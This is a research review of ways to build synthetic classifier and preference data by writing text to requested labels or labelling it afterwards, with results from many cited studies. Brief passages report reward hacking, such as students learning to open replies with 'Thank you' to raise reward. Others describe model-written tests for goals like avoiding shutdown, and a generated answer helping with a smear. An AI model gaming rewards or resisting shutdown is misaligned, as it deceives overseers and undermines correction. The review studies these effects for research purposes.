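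Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, tested the premise for text. They trained several kinds of classifier on nine datasets, using between 128 examples and the full set. One was an ordinary encoder, which reads a text and outputs a label. Another learned to predict a text word by word given its label, then classified each new text by choosing the label that made it most probable. This second method is q in practice if all labels are equally common.

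At 12 layers, the largest size Kasa and colleagues tried, the generative classifier beat the encoder when examples were scarce. Its lead shrank as the data grew, and it fell behind on the full datasets. At one layer, the smallest size, the encoder was the better choice. The premise thus holds for developers with plenty of labelled data, but it may fail for those with little, who have the most reason to generate more. However, Kasa and colleagues trained every model from scratch, so their results may not carry over to pretrained models such as GPT-2 and RoBERTa.

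A more recent experiment is harder to reconcile with the premise. In *Better as Generators Than Classifiers*, Pecher, Cegin and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3 70B write up to 200 texts for each label, covering four tasks and 11 languages. Smaller models trained on these texts classified real ones about 10 percentage points more accurately, on average, than Llama 3 70B did when asked directly. The gains were largest in languages with little training text, such as Welsh and Telugu. Sentiment was an exception, with a fine-tuned smaller model scoring about 5 points below Llama in English and German.

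*Text Classification in the LLM Era* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a much simpler student, a logistic regression trained only on synthetic data. The regression matched or beat every open language model that classified without examples, again except on sentiment.

These results show that a student trained on a large model's writing can perform better than the large model's direct answers would suggest, but not that the labels the large model was asked to write for are more accurate than labels it would assign afterwards. Pecher and colleagues included ten human-written examples in the writing prompt and none in the classification prompt, and their students also had knowledge from their own pretraining. A fairer test would have Llama relabel the texts it wrote and train a second student on the new labels.

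### The two orders with newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the ablation with a generator from 2025 or 2026. The original result depended heavily on how badly GPT-2 followed requested labels, and newer models do better on at least some tasks. Proebsting and Poliak checked GPT-4's output by hand and found that 94.3% of the requested labels were right, though this can't be compared directly with GPT-2's 72% because the tasks differ. Relabelling with a classifier that is right 90% of the time would improve a set in which 72% of the labels are correct, but damage one in which 94% are.

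On harder tasks, generated text still doesn't always match its requested label. *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), which concerns course reviews with separate opinions about up to 20 aspects of teaching, describes generated labels as often not matching the text. Accurate labels are also not enough to train a good student model. In Yousefiramandi and Cooney's patent experiments, a language model's rating of how well texts fitted their requested labels correlated at 0.58 with the student's score. They argue that a student also needs varied texts, and that checking one document at a time cannot measure variety.

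*Two Directions for Clinical Data Generation with Large Language Models* is the closest comparison using large language models, and its results favour label-first data. Experts checked 100 sentences from each set and accepted about 85% of the labels in GPT-4's invented notes, but only about 55% of those that Llama 65B assigned to real hospital records. On real records, a student model choosing among nine categories of sign and symptom was 68% accurate with human-labelled data alone, 69% with Llama's labels added and 73% with GPT-4's notes added.

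The comparison between the two orders was unfair because GPT-4 was the stronger model and had written its notes to illustrate the categories, while Llama had to interpret what hospital staff wrote for their own purposes. Llama labelled "Her husband is a pediatric neurologist" as a relative's concern about the patient, and took "without lymphadenopathy" for a physical change. Such errors remained even though Llama had reviewed its labels and given a reason for each. The comparison does show that real text can be much harder to label than text a model has invented.

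### What the student inherits from the labeller

Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, examined what happens to student models when a language model supplies all their labels. The texts were real, which isolates the effect of the labels. Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters labelled the training texts from a prompt with three examples. Lu and Smith trained the student, RoBERTa-base, on either these labels or human ones, with at most 5,000 texts per dataset. They trained each student five times and tested it against human labels.

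The four datasets were film reviews (IMDB), product descriptions (Ecommerce), political manifestos (Manifestos) and offensive tweets (Toxic). Each cell in the table lists the results with human labels, labels from the 3B model and labels from the 7B model, in that order. Macro-F1 gives each class equal weight, however rare it is.

| Dataset | Accuracy (%) | Macro-F1 | Predictions identical in all five runs (%) |
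|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 93.8 / 93.3 / 93.0 | 93.8 / 93.3 / 92.9 | 90.0 / 89.7 / 86.6 |
| Ecommerce | 96.3 / 66.1 / 92.7 | 96.2 / 66.6 / 92.9 | 95.2 / 70.1 / 69.4 |
| Manifestos | 83.6 / 66.0 / 71.5 | 79.4 / 41.9 / 60.6 | 82.0 / 50.0 / 30.5 |
| Toxic | 91.1 / 86.9 / 83.9 | 75.2 / 65.2 / 56.5 | 88.5 / 47.4 / 77.5 |

Training on model-made labels barely reduced performance on film reviews but reduced it a lot on manifestos. On tweets, the 7B model's labels lowered accuracy by about 7 points and macro-F1 by nearly 19, because the student did worst on the rare classes, so accuracy alone understates the damage. Lu and Smith found the same weakness in the language model that had labelled the texts when they read through the errors.

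The students also became less consistent. On Ecommerce, the student trained on the 7B model's labels was nearly as accurate as the one trained on human labels, but its five training runs agreed on only 69% of the products, compared with 95% for human labels. A developer who trained one classifier and checked only its accuracy would not notice that another run would have sorted many products differently. The larger labeller didn't reliably help. It raised accuracy but lowered consistency on manifestos, and did the opposite on tweets.

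More data brought diminishing returns sooner than it did with human labels. Lu and Smith explain this by splitting the student's expected error into two parts. If P is the true distribution of labels for a text, P_S the language model's and P̂ the student's, then approximately

expected error ≈ KL(P ‖ P_S) + E[KL(P_S ‖ P̂)]

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and E an average over possible training sets. More data shrinks the second term, since the student comes to imitate the labeller more closely. The gap between the labeller and the truth remains. This is the pull towards h from He and colleagues' argument, with a labeller that is a poor target. Lu and Smith suggest that the labeller's errors also make training less stable, but acknowledge that they have no rigorous account of how.

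Lu and Smith tried two repairs for the 7B model's labels, both of which use some human labels. The first replaced the labels the model was least sure of with human ones. The student's accuracy stayed about the same or fell on every dataset, so the model's uncertainty was a poor guide to its damaging mistakes. The second prompted the model several times with different examples and substituted a human label wherever its answer changed. This brought accuracy to within about 2 points of a student trained on human labels on every dataset. Lu and Smith conclude that neither repair stabilises training, but with repeated prompting the students became about as consistent as those trained on human labels on three datasets, and only tweets showed no improvement. This repair needs several model calls per text as well as the human labels.

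Both labellers were small, and Lu and Smith accept that the problem should shrink as models get better at matching human labels. Other researchers have had better results. *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026) cites Pangakis and Wolken as showing that a language model's labels can train classifiers effectively. According to *Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation* (2025), an earlier study found that GPT-3.5 labelled more accurately than human annotators on four of five types of task, at about a twentieth of the cost. Lu and Smith object that much of this literature compares average scores and seldom checks whether repeated runs agree.

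They also point out that a developer with plenty of real unlabelled text should label that text instead of generating more. Synthetic text adds the generator's errors about what people write to the labeller's errors about what the text means. This advice is consistent with the method of He and colleagues, who designed it for tasks where real text is missing.

Lu and Smith could measure the labeller's errors because their test sets had human labels. Many developers have no human-labelled test set. Apartsin and Aperstein report that most studies of synthetic clinical communication test the student on synthetic messages held back from training. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), one language model wrote and screened both the training data and the test, so the student's accuracy measures only its agreement with that model. If that model consistently makes a mistake,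 the test would count the mistake as correct. Such a test can still reveal instability. Two students trained on the full dataset gave different answers to 9.5% of the test items.

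## Filtering and correcting labels after text was written to order

A developer can correct a dataset of text written to requested labels instead of generating a new one without them. A second reader, human or model, can check whether each item fits its label, and the developer can then discard or relabel the items that don't. Discarding is simpler because the checker only has to recognise that a label doesn't fit, and the generator can easily write more items than the developer needs.

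### Keeping the items a second model agrees with

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2023) used this method to write tests for language models. The tests measured which political views, personality traits and goals, such as avoiding being shut down, a model expressed in its answers. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

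For each of 133 such traits, they described a person (or an AI system) who had it, then asked a generator for statements that this person would agree with but others would not. A second prompt swapped "agree" and "disagree". The generator wrote 5,000 statements for each prompt, and each statement took its label from the prompt that produced it.

A reward model then checked each statement. Its input contained the description of the person, the statement and two possible replies, one saying the person would agree and the other saying they would disagree. The input did not indicate which label the prompt had requested. The model scored each reply, and Lambert's formula turns the two scores into a probability for each label. For each label, Perez and colleagues kept the 500 statements with the highest probability of fitting it, or fewer if the reward model gave the requested label the higher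 probability for fewer than 500. They turned each statement into a yes/no question that asks a model whether it would say such a thing.

For each trait, three crowd workers rated each of at least 100 items. A majority agreed with 95.5% of the labels and found 94.5% of them unambiguous, and the average rating for relevance was 4.4 out of 5. All these items had already passed the filter, so the ratings don't show how many wrong labels it removed. Perez and colleagues left another group of tests unfiltered, which allows a rough comparison. For these tests, the generator invented biographies of users with particular opinions, to see whether models would echo those opinions. A majority of raters still agreed with 93% of the labels, so the generator may have needed little correction on simple requests.

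Filtering also left errors in a harder set of tests, multiple-choice questions about risks from advanced AI. Each prompt gave the generator five handwritten examples, and it produced 60,000 candidates. The reward model scored each one for relevance and for how well its label fit, and Perez and colleagues kept the best 500. Raters agreed with 93% of the labels in the finished tests, compared with 97% for questions that crowd workers had written from similar instructions.

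### What the filter discards

The filter for statements kept at most a tenth of the candidates. If 4,000 of the 5,000 statements under one label were correctly labeled, the filter would still discard at least 3,500 of those 4,000. Which correct statements survive depends on which ones are easiest for the reward model to classify.

Perez and colleagues noticed that it sometimes favoured "prototypical" statements, which made the tests less varied. A rater who checked the psychopathy items had expected "more items to be in the middle of the polarity scale", but found mostly blatant ones, such as "I have no remorse". A model could reject all the blatant statements and still accept a milder statement of the same attitude that the test leaves out.

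Quality also differed between labels. In most of the sets that Perez and colleagues checked for this difference, the reward model was more confident about the items under one label than under the other, though the better label varied from set to set. One rater found the items under one label more repetitive and suggested there was less to say on that side. A set with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" items can therefore still have better items under one label. Quality was also lower for complicated or unusual traits, and for statements attributed to "an AI system" instead of "a person".

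Much of this evidence uses the reward model's confidence as a measure of quality. To check that measure, Perez and colleagues compared it with human ratings across ten datasets and found that raters agreed with more of the labels in datasets with higher average confidence. This supports using confidence to rank whole datasets, but it is weaker evidence that the filter picks the right statements within a dataset.

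A correctly labeled statement can also pass the filter without testing the trait. Perez and colleagues requested statements that someone who shares the philosopher Derek Parfit's beliefs would disagree with. The generator produced "I support slavery". Parfit would have disagreed, but so would almost everyone else. The filter checks only whether this person would agree or disagree, so it cannot detect the problem. Perez and colleagues concluded that they should have asked for statements that other philosophers would accept.

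Balancing the labels across a whole set also does not remove giveaway cues. When Perez and colleagues plotted the statements by similarity, they found topics in which one label was much more common than the other, so a statement's topic helps predict its label.

### Later criticism of the tests

Dev (2024) argued in *Can We Rely on Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking?* that model-written tests differ from human-written ones in structure, formatting and style, and that these differences bias models' answers. He warned that a developer could release an unsafe model because a faulty test had missed the danger.

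A longer critique, *Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking*, came out of a training programme for safety researchers in October 2024 and examined the tests of Perez and colleagues directly. Some questions or answer options were missing, and some options contained hints. Models responded very differently to human-written and model-written questions in the same category. However, the paper also found faults in the human-written questions, so the generator and the filter cannot be responsible for all the faults. Another language model produced some of the paper's quality scores.

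The hints show a weakness in filtering by label. An option that reveals what the question is testing makes the intended answer easier to confirm, so a reward model that scores how well the label fits could score that option higher than a subtler one.

Perez and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. A year before the longer critique, Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) acknowledged that many existing test suites were limited indicators of a model's capabilities or safety, but this was a general remark about the field.

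### Why varied text fits its labels less well

A developer can try to prevent repetition as the data is being written, but this tends to produce more wrong labels. Chung, Kamar and Amershi (2023), in *Increasing Diversity While Maintaining Accuracy*, measured this trade-off on eight classification tasks, including the sentiment of film reviews, emotions in tweets and clickbait headlines. GPT-3 wrote at least 5,600 texts to requested labels for each dataset, and BERT was trained on these texts.

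Chung and colleagues made the text more varied in two ways. One was to raise the temperature, a setting that controls how readily a model picks unlikely words. The model gives each possible next word a score z, and its probability of choosing that word is proportional to e^(z/T), where T is the temperature. If "wonderful" scores two points more than "tedious" as the next word in a positive review, the model is nearly 800 times as likely to choose "wonderful" at a temperature of 0.3. At 1.3, the highest setting they used, it is less than five times as likely.

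The other method, logit suppression, counts the words generated so far and lowers the scores of the 100 most frequent ones by up to 7.5 points. At a temperature of 1, the full reduction divides a word's odds by about 1,800. This discourages the generator from repeating a phrase such as "swimming in a pool" thousands of times. But a word can become frequent because it reliably satisfies the request. If "wonderful" has appeared in most of the positive reviews, suppressing it removes both a cue and the generator's easiest way to write a positive review.

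Both methods increased variety but made the labels less accurate, and suppression reduced accuracy more. Chung and colleagues found that either method alone still improved the student. Using both helped little more than a high temperature alone, apparently because the added variety came with too many wrong labels.

### Replacing labels and removing irrelevant text

To find out how much harm the wrong labels did, Chung and colleagues replaced them. They call this an "oracle" study because it assumes access to a very good labeller. In seven tasks the labeller was a classifier trained on the task's original data, and for film reviews it was GPT-3 with 18 labelled examples. They used the labeller to relabel every generated text, then trained a new student on the result.

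For the most varied data, replacing the labels raised the student's accuracy by an average of 14.4 percentage points over the eight tasks. Chung and colleagues write "14.4%" but specify absolute accuracy. The table compares this result with the least varied data, based on three differences they report: 14.4 points from replacing labels in the varied data, 9.4 points from adding variety with the requested labels, and 17.8 points from adding variety with the replaced labels.

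| Student's accuracy compared with the top-left cell | Requested labels | Replaced labels |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.3, no suppression | 0 | +6.0 points |
| Temperature 1.3, with suppression | +9.4 points | +23.8 points |

Varied text helped almost twice as much when the labels were correct. A developer with a good labeller can therefore let the generator produce more varied text and correct the labels afterwards.

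The 14.4-point gain is an estimate of how much good labels help, but many developers could not achieve it this way. A developer with enough original data to train the labeller could train the student on that data instead. The replacement labels also pass on what the labeller learned from the original data, which the student could not have learned from the generated texts alone.

Chung and colleagues also tested a cheaper version, in which the good labeller checks only 90, 180 or 270 texts. Simple classifiers learn from those and score the rest. For each possible label, the final score is

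0.7 × (classifier's confidence) + 0.3 × (1 if the prompt requested this label, otherwise 0)

and the highest score wins. Another label can therefore displace the requested one only if the classifiers' confidence in it is higher by more than about 0.43. With 180 checked texts, about 3% of a typical dataset, students trained on the most varied data were more accurate than GPT-3 was when it classified the test items itself from a few examples.

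The other repair was to remove texts that were outside the task or that none of the labels fit. One of the researchers looked for these in a sample of 360 texts per task. About 21% of the generated tweets were out of scope, but the share was no higher than 4% in any other task. Four tasks had so few of these texts that Chung and colleagues left those tasks out of the experiment. For the remaining four, they trained a classifier on the sample and used it to filter the full datasets. The students did not consistently improve, even when Chung and colleagues compared datasets of equal size.

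Three of these four tasks had few texts to remove. Chung and colleagues also suspect that the filter discarded texts near the boundary between two labels, which a student needs to learn where the boundary lies. Replacing a label keeps such a text in the dataset. The researchers describe their study of removal as incomplete, so a better filter might still help.

### Marking student answers by hand

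In *Is Lunch Free Yet?*, Bexte and Zesch (2025) had people correct the labels. They studied automatic scoring of short answers to school science questions. A teacher with a new question has no marked answers for training a scorer, so Bexte and Zesch tested whether a language model could generate some.

The real answers came from a public collection that sorts answers into five categories: correct, partially correct, contradictory, irrelevant and "non-domain", which covers replies with no science in them, such as "By not being good". For each of 84 questions, a compressed version of DeepSeek-V2 with 15.7 billion parameters wrote 100 answers per category, ten at a time and without being shown examples. Bexte and Zesch tested the trained scorers on real student answers and measured macro-F1.

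The best scorer reached 0.55 when trained on real answers but only 0.28 when trained on the generated ones. DeepSeek-V2 scored 0.21 when it marked the real answers directly, the same score as always choosing the most common category. Adding more generated answers, up to 500 per question, did not help.

To find out why, three annotators re-marked 250 generated answers for each of three questions. The questions asked how to use a magnet to tell whether a key is iron or aluminium, how lengthening a plucked string changes its pitch, and what a controlled experiment is. The annotators saw the answers in random order without the requested labels. Each answer received the mark that at least two annotators gave it, and the annotators discussed the 62 answers that all three marked differently.

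| Requested label | Magnet | String | Experiment | All three questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24% | 44% | 46% | 38% |
| Partially correct | 34% | 28% | 36% | 33% |
| Contradictory | 36% | 52% | 28% | 39% |
| Irrelevant | 74% | 94% | 70% | 79% |
| Non-domain | 88% | 58% | 72% | 73% |
| All labels | 51% | 55% | 50% | 52% |

Only about half the answers matched the request. The model was much better at writing off-topic answers than at controlling the correctness of on-topic ones. Even when the prompt asked for correct answers about the string, 14 of the 50 contradicted the right answer. Bexte and Zesch suggest that the model struggled to produce ten different correct answers at once. A question with one short right answer leaves little room for variation, so this may be another case of variety reducing label accuracy.

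The annotators also disagreed with each other. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.45 to 0.91 on the real answers to these questions, but only from 0.31 to 0.59 on the generated ones. The final human labels had a kappa of 0.34 to 0.45 with the requested labels. On the experiment question, one annotator, who had not seen the requested labels, agreed more with them (0.63) than with either of the other annotators (0.41 and 0.31). Many of the "wrong" labels were therefore matters of judgement, especially between correct and partially correct, and the 52% depends partly on who did the marking.

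The corrected labels nevertheless produced much better scorers. This table gives macro-F1 on the real answers, averaged over the three questions.

| Training answers | Logistic regression | BERT | Fine-tuned SBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 real | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| 40 generated, requested labels | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 40 generated, corrected labels | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 250 generated, requested labels | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
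| 250 generated, corrected labels | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.58 |

SBERT gives each new answer the label of the most similar marked answer. A single close match with the right label is therefore enough to score an answer correctly, which may explain why SBERT gained the most. It was the only scorer that consistently did better with 250 corrected answers than with 40 real ones.

The jump from 0.06 to 0.58 overstates the effect of the corrections. The 250 requested labels were evenly divided among the five categories, unlike the real answers, and the corrections also changed that balance. Bexte and Zesch therefore repeated the comparison with equal numbers of answers per category. Average scores stayed below 0.2 with the requested labels, however many answers they added, but rose with the corrected labels. The corrections themselves clearly helped, though on only three questions.

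Marking the generated answers still takes considerable work. A teacher who can collect 40 real answers would get most of the benefit by marking those instead of 250 invented ones. Generated answers are most useful before any student has seen the question.

*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) describes a way to reduce such labour. A language model flags suspicious entries in two datasets that pair sentences with translations into formal logic, and people check those entries first. The method relies on models rarely flagging a correct translation, so people waste little time on false alarms. The model may still miss errors, and the paper recommends checking on a small sample that false alarms are rare before using the method with a new model or dataset. Lu and Smith's failed attempt to use a model's uncertainty to find damaging labels is a reason for that caution.

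Both correction experiments used generators that are now old or small, as did He and colleagues with GPT-2, so newer models may leave less to correct. Bexte and Zesch acknowledge that models other than DeepSeek-V2 may behave differently.

### The wording that relabelling leaves behind

Correcting the labels does not change the text. The generated student answers were about twice as long as the real ones, even though the prompt asked for short answers, and they used a much wider vocabulary. When asked for non-domain answers, the model often wrote questions, such as "Isn't that something scientists use to test ideas?" A scorer could learn to treat a question mark as a sign of a non-domain answer, but a real student might write something vague instead.

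By the annotators' counts, 113 of the 750 answers carried the label "non-domain" after the correction, and 109 of them came from the prompt that had requested it. Any such habit peculiar to that prompt would therefore remain almost perfectly tied to the label. The label "irrelevant" had changed much more. It now covered 269 answers, only 119 of which came from its own prompt. The other 150 came from four other prompts, and the mix of wording would weaken a cue peculiar to any one of them.

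Relabelling can therefore weaken a giveaway cue as a side effect, but only if the generator often wrote text that didn't match the requested label. GPT-4 usually produced the false captions it was asked for, so relabelling them would change few labels and leave the cues in place.

Relabeling texts can also create a cue. Chung and colleagues point out that if one prompt mostly produces texts that belong under another label, that other label fills up with the prompt's phrasing. They ran into this problem when they tried to correct labels during generation and request more texts for whichever label had become rare.

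### Audits before a record enters the dataset

In some of the medical pipelines that Apartsin and Aperstein survey, the prompt sets the label and a separate judge checks each record before admitting it. In their clearest example, Gemma 2, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, wrote 1,273 messages as if from cancer patients. Each message had one of seven labels for the patient's main psychological response and one of three for the level of distress. No message could name its own label. This rule kept out the most obvious cue, which relabelling could not have removed from the text. Two models from other developers, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-32B, then graded the quality of every message.

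The account of this study gives no rejection rate, so the audit's effect on the data is unknown. The students' results suggest that some simple cues may have remained after the audit. On the seven responses, a classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.856, while DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, scored 0.834, so particular words were evidently strong clues to the label. Real patients may choose their words in the same way, but the test messages were also synthetic, so they could not show whether patients do. DistilBERT did better on the level of distress, scoring 0.864 to the word-frequency classifier's 0.805.

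Apartsin and Aperstein list two other studies under the same pattern, both with less thorough checks. In one, GPT-4o-mini wrote hospital discharge summaries in Hebrew and marked the phrases that recorded clinical decisions. The check confirmed that each marked phrase appeared word for word in its summary. It would catch a label for a phrase that wasn't in the summary, but not a label that recorded stopping a drug as starting it.

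One study shows why the model that checks the labels should be different from the one that wrote the text. Researchers had GPT-4o-mini write about 3,000 messages as if from women recovering from caesarean sections, each to a requested level of severity. When the same model later classified 750 of them, it gave the requested level for 98%. The messages may fit their labels that well, or GPT-4o-mini may apply the same idea of "urgent" when it reads as when it writes. Apartsin and Aperstein say the labels still need validation.

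## Preference pairs labelled by the prompt that produced them

Relabelling improved most of the datasets described so far, but it can make a dataset worse. The clearest case is preference pairs, in which a label marks the better of two answers to a prompt. That label is easier to satisfy than "positive review" or "correct answer", because the preferred answer only has to be better than the other one.

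### Asking a model which answer is better

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback generates a pair of answers first and labels it afterwards. *Constitutional AI* (2022) used this method to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. A model answers the same prompt twice, and the two answers differ only because sampling is random. A labeller model then receives the conversation, an instruction such as "Please choose the response that is more helpful", and the two answers marked (A) and (B). The probabilities it assigns to replying "(A)" or "(B)" become a soft label. Many such labelled pairs are used to train a reward model for reinforcement learning.

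The labeller's choice can depend on which answer comes first, and *HRLAIF* (2024) includes a step to remove this bias. The paper also reports that AI labels matched human preferences well on some prompt categories and poorly on others.

### Writing a better and a worse answer to order

Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *RLCD*, proposed a label-first alternative. The name stands for Reinforcement Learning from Contrastive Distillation.

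1. The developer makes two copies of a conversation that is waiting for the assistant's reply.
2. One copy gets a short encouraging description just before the reply, such as "(giving a helpful response)". The other gets a discouraging one, "(giving an unhelpful response)".
3. The same model answers both copies.
4. The developer marks the answer to the encouraging copy as preferred. No person or model reads either answer.

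The reward model and the reinforcement learning then work as before.

Yang and colleagues show a conversation that went through both pipelines, with Meta's LLaMA-7B as generator and labeller. The user has asked how to ruin someone's reputation and now wants to make a damaging accusation. In the AI-feedback pair, one answer suggests making the accusation in a tweet, and the other suggests wording it more generally. Both help with the smear, so there is little reason to prefer either, but the labeller gave the second a 58% probability of being the better answer.

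In the RLCD pair, the answer to the encouraging prompt begins "That's a bad idea for multiple reasons" and warns of the consequences. The other answer begins "By all means, please do". The first is clearly more ethical, which matches its label.

Other pairs came out worse. When a user asked how to vandalise a mailbox, the encouraging prompt produced "OK then. The correct sequence of events follows" and a plan for a prank letter. The discouraging prompt produced a muddled reply about email settings. Because the prompts determined the label, the prank plan was marked as the better reply. With AI feedback on the same conversation, the labeller had to choose between an insult and a refusal, and sensibly favoured the refusal.

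### How far apart the answers should be

Yang and colleagues explain the advantage of contrasting prompts with a simplified model. Suppose the quality of an answer follows a normal distribution whose mean depends on the prompt and whose standard deviation is 1. A labeller misjudges each answer by a random error and picks the one that seems better. If the error has standard deviation s, the labeller is right about two answers to the same prompt with probability

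1/2 + arctan(1/s)/π

This gives 75% when s is 1. In a simulation by Yang and colleagues, the labeller was only 52.8% accurate on pairs whose true qualities differed by at most 0.2.

With contrasting prompts, let Δ be the difference between the two mean qualities. The requested label is then right with probability

Φ(Δ/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 50% if the prompts make no difference and 98% if Δ is 3. The request matches the 75% labeller once Δ reaches about 0.95. Halving the labeller's error raises its accuracy to 85%, and the prompts must then be about 1.5 apart to match it.

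A wide gap gives the reward model few close comparisons. When Δ is 3, about 1% of pairs differ by at most 0.2, compared with about 11% of same-prompt pairs. In that 1%, the requested label is still right 57.4% of the time, because the better answer is more likely to have come from the encouraging prompt.

Real labels were much less accurate than 98%. Yang and colleagues checked them against a separate reward model trained on human preferences:

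| Labels that agree with the separate reward model | AI feedback, 7B | RLCD, 7B | AI feedback, 30B | RLCD, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 44% | 54% | 46% | 60% |
| Helpfulness | 56% | 68% | 66% | 74% |

The separate model also makes mistakes, so these figures are only a rough guide to accuracy. They are some evidence that the requested labels are the better of two noisy sources. At 7B, the harmlessness labels were barely better than chance.

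### RLCD against AI feedback

The main experiment covered three tasks, each with about 40,000 prompts: harmless replies in conversations that were often offensive, helpful replies to requests for information or advice, and story outlines. LLaMA models with 7 or 30 billion parameters generated the pairs, and the student was always LLaMA-7B.

People compared 200 pairs of student outputs per test on an eight-point scale. Yang and colleagues converted each rating into two scores that add up to 9, so a tie gives each output 4.5. GPT-4 made 1,000 comparisons, choosing one output as better in each. Some harmlessness instructions also asked for helpfulness, so the outputs for those instructions received separate ratings for harmlessness and helpfulness.

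| RLCD compared with AI feedback | 7B pairs: human scores | 7B pairs: GPT-4 prefers RLCD | 30B pairs: human scores | 30B pairs: GPT-4 prefers RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 5.62 / 3.38 | 84.8% | 4.71 / 4.29 | 60.3% |
| Helpfulness on the same prompts | 4.64 / 4.36 | 71.0% | 4.50 / 4.50 | 55.3% |
| Helpfulness task | 5.88 / 3.12 | 85.4% | 4.51 / 4.49 | 47.8% |
| Story outlines | 5.97 / 3.03 | 78.5% | 4.76 / 4.24 | 35.9% |

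RLCD's large lead at 7B mostly disappeared at 30B. People still rated RLCD equal or slightly better, but GPT-4 preferred AI feedback on two of the four measures. People and GPT-4 disagreed most about the 30B outlines, where they chose the same output 59% of the time.

This comparison changes the answers as well as the labels. To isolate the effect of the labels, Yang and colleagues kept RLCD's answers and had the LLaMA model that wrote them relabel the pairs using the AI-feedback instructions. GPT-4 then compared student models trained on the two sets of labels.

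| GPT-4 prefers the student trained on requested labels | 7B | 30B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 86.0% | 54.6% |
| Helpfulness on the same prompts | 75.8% | 53.2% |
| Helpfulness task | 86.3% | 47.3% |
| Story outlines | 88.8% | 36.4% |

LLaMA-7B was evidently better at writing a contrast than at recognising one afterwards. With the 30B model, relabelling improved the outlines but made little difference on most measures. He et al. got the opposite of the 7B result when they replaced requested labels, but their labeller had trained on real labelled examples of the task, while LLaMA-7B had only an instruction.

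The AI-feedback baseline could also have been stronger. When Yang and colleagues added worked examples to the 30B labeller's harmlessness prompt, GPT-4 preferred the resulting student to RLCD's on harmlessness (57.9%), but still preferred RLCD's on helpfulness (56.9%). The AI-feedback student mostly gave a stock reply that apologised and offered to ask questions.

### The style of the prompt

An encouraging prompt can change an answer's tone, length and vocabulary along with its quality. If those differences recur across the dataset, the reward model can learn to use them to predict which answer was labelled as preferred.

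Yang and colleagues tried to prevent this by keeping the two prompts in each pair as similar in form as possible. They also removed many mentions of politeness, because in early trials the student quickly learned to open replies with "Thank you" or "Sorry", which raised its reward. In another experiment, where the prompts asked only for harmlessness, the student often gave replies unrelated to the conversation. GPT-4 still judged it less harmful than the AI-feedback student 80.3% of the time.

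Length may be another cue. On the helpfulness task at 7B, RLCD's student averaged 118 tokens (words or parts of words), while the AI-feedback student averaged 35. Longer answers can be more helpful, so this isn't necessarily a fault. Length also doesn't explain all of GPT-4's choices, since RLCD's 30B outlines were longer too and GPT-4 preferred the shorter ones.

A reward model that has learned only the style of the prompts should do badly on answers written without them. Yang and colleagues tested theirs on 2,000 pairs that people had labelled. On helpfulness, RLCD's reward models agreed with the human label 64.4% (7B) and 66.7% (30B) of the time, so they had learned something beyond the prompts' style. On harmlessness they agreed only 52.4% and 55.9% of the time, which could reflect wrong labels, reliance on the prompts' style, or both. Reward models trained on AI feedback scored lower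 on harmlessness, at 35.6% and 45.7%. Yang and colleagues suggest that a small labeller asked which answer is "less harmful" may pick the worse one because the instruction contains the word "harmful".

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) show in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* how strongly a consistent difference in style can affect a student. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the student on preference pairs without a separate reward model, to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer answers with three bold headings over answers with two. Training raised the model's average from 5.9 headings per answer to 81.1.

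In *ICON²*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in pairs made with opposing system prompts, the standing instructions a chat model receives before a conversation. They compared these with pairs made by activation steering, which shifts the model's internal activations towards or away from a quality while it writes. They used DPO to train students based on Llama 3 and Qwen2 on both kinds of pair. The table gives the share of pairs on which the student had learned to favour the preferred answer, and its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended answers.

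| Student and source of pairs | Pairs learned after 100 steps | Pairs learned after 600 steps | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, before preference training | – | – | 5.59% |
| Llama 3, opposing prompts | 98% | 99% | 5.90% |
| Llama 3, steering | 68% | 86% | 16.07% |
| Qwen2, before preference training | – | – | 9.95% |
| Qwen2, opposing prompts | 97% | 99% | 9.75% |
| Qwen2, steering | 71% | 85% | 17.24% |

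The students learned to tell the prompted answers apart almost perfectly, but their own answers hardly improved. Chen and colleagues conclude that the students had learned superficial cues. That is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by removing any cue, and a student could also learn quickly from pairs in which one answer is obviously terrible.

The result is not evidence against requested labels in general, because the steered pairs had them too. Chen and colleagues marked the answer steered towards the quality as preferred. They chose the steering strength by having a separate reward model score both answers. Its scores matched the requested label on 93.5% of pairs at the chosen strength. Stronger steering raised this to 99.8%, but they rejected it because very easy pairs might teach the student little and encourage reward hacking (raising the score without improving the answers).

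### Judging pairs that already have a label

Nobody seems to have repeated Yang and colleagues' relabelling test with models from 2025 or 2026 and contrasting prompts. Geng and colleagues ran a similar test in which they labelled each answer by the model that wrote it, always preferring Qwen 2.5 3B's answers to those of the weaker 1.5B version. GPT-4o relabelled the pairs and agreed with 80.5% of the original labels. An 8-billion-parameter student averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks before training, 63.4 after training on the original labels and 62.9 after training on GPT-4o's. Labelling the pairs by reading the answers brought no overall benefit, even though GPT-4o is a much stronger labeller than LLaMA-7B.

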